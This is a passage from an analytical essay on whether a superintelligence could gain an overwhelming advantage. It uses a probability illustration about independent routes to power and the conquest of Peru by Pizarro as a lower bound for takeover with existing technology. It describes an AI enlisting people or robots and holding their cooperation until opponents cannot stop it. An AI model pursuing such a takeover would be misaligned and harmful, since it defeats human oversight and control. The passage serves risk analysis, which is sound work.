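A failed example should weaken the case for a superintelligence gaining an overwhelming advantage more if the alternatives could fail for the same reason. Suppose a superintelligence had ten possible routes to such an advantage, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The probability that at least one would work is 89%, and ruling out nanotechnology would lower that only to 87%. But if nanotechnology failed because new machines need years of experiments, the same obstacle would probably affect most of the other nine routes. Evidence that experiments are unavoidably slow would therefore weaken the argument much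 more than evidence only that diamond is a poor material, which weakens it only slightly.

Without superhuman engineering, the argument has to rest on what an AI could do with existing technology. Human achievement again provides a useful lower bound. Small groups have sometimes taken control of large states, as Francisco Pizarro did in Peru after arriving at Cajamarca with 168 soldiers. He had steel, horses and guns, which the Incas lacked, but nothing like diamond machinery. Civil war and epidemic disease had also weakened the empire, and he had thousands of local allies. To repeat such a success, an AI would need people or robots to act for it, and would have to keep their cooperation until its opponents could no longer stop it.
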